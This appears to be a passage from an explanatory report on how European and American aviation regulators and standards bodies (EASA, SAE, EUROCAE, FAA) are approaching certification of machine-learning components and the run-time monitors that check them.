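EASA will initially accept learned components only at development assurance level C or below, on a scale from A, for items whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for those whose failure has no safety effect. Level B is for "hazardous" failures. The FAA puts a missing resolution advisory from ACAS Xa in that category, so a network whose failure could suppress one would probably be too critical. So would a camera that is the only source of guidance for an automatic landing in fog. EASA also doesn't allow applicants to reduce the assurance level of items inside a learned component, so adding a good conventional monitor may not be enough to get such a camera approved. EASA plans to revisit the level C limit as experience grows.

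### The European proposals in 2026

EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. They respond to the requirements for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act, and EASA intends them as a general framework that it can extend across aviation. *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, EASA's plan for this rulemaking, bases the work on Issue 2 of the concept paper.

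In Halldale's aviation training article *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says the proposals address uncertain outputs and behaviour on data from outside the intended domain. Organisations will have to define measurable performance indicators and detect deviations from them. The proposals also prohibit learning during operation, so retraining has to happen offline and reach the aircraft as a controlled update. This makes monitoring easier because a threshold fitted to one version of a network stays matched to it until the next update.

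The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' associations, told Halldale that AI systems may stop giving answers at the limits of their operational design domain (ODD), or produce made-up answers without any warning to the user. The runway network's 184-metre error was of the second kind, since its output looked normal. The association wants humans to remain the only decision-makers and considers "black box" systems unsuitable if people can't understand or track how they reach their outputs.

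EASA's concept paper is more permissive. If engineers cannot fully explain a network, they may reduce the remaining risk by monitoring its outputs and switching to a conventional backup. If EASA adopted the association's position strictly, even a very good monitor might not make the runway network acceptable. The case for EASA's approach depends on whether the monitor can catch errors that nobody can explain, which is why its independence is important.

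The consultation closed in March 2026. As of 10 September, EASA had not responded to the comments, according to Ryan (2026) in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. EASA had also not yet issued a second proposal, which will apply the framework to individual areas of aviation. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* had reported that EASA planned this proposal for 2026. The rulemaking plan includes changes to all related certification specifications, so the second proposal could connect monitors to the rules on cockpit alerts.

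EASA (2026) has also proposed an Issue 3 of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems, and invited comments until 12 August. In early December, EASA's *More information on the concept paper consultation* still listed it as a proposal. Alerts matter even more at Level 3A, where a person might supervise a fleet of drones and step in only when alerted, and so would have no reason to look for an error that the monitor missed.

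In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants how they have dealt with alerts, overrides and training, and whether the human role is realistic in abnormal conditions. It warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

### The joint standard and American guidance

SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a standard for machine learning in aircraft and air traffic systems, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. Their 2025 presentation to the FAA, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, describes the seventh draft, which covers networks that learn from labelled examples and don't change in service. For aircraft, the draft allows systems up to level C, the same limit as in EASA's paper. For air traffic systems, it allows some software levels that EASA initially excludes, so a controller's tool could comply with the standard and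 still be too safety-critical for EASA to accept.

The draft treats a deployed network as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. But the committee also equates safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds and an accepted level of error, so a "correct" network can still make errors. An applicant would have to justify how many errors are acceptable and show that the monitor catches enough of the dangerous ones.

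SAE's first ballot on the standard ended in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE opened a consultation that August, and SAE planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication in June. It is unclear whether the standard came out on schedule. EUROCAE lists a document with supporting information for June 2027.

The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance sets out planned work but no requirements for monitors. It distinguishes "learned" systems, which stay fixed in service, from "learning" systems, which keep changing, and favours introducing AI gradually and using industry standards. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), an American report on research from 2021 to 2024, examines run-time assurance, in which a monitor watches a system during operation and can hand control to a backup. It recommends new standards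 and certification processes for AI, and more research on real-time monitoring and on how people work with these systems.

The first issue of the joint standard won't cover how to turn a monitor's output into a crew alert, because the committee has left human factors out of scope. EUROCAE is preparing a separate report on human factors, with a target date of 31 December 2026.
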